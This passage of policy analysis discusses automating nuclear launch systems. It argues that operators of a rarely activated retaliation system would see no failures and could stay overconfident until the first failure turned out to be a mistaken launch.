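The older powers would also be beginners at automation. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects AI to spread into nuclear forces everywhere and thinks the world has only begun to learn about the dangers. American officers would have more experience with false alarms than Pakistani officers, but no more experience with letting a machine launch a missile.

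Operators may also find it harder to get past the first stage with a launch system than with most technologies, because people usually lose their excessive trust in a machine by seeing it fail. The operators of an early-warning program might see it mistake a satellite for a missile several times a year. But if a retaliation system is switched on for only a week every five years and does nothing, its operators see no failures. Its clean record could keep them overconfident for decades, and the first failure they see could be a mistaken launch.
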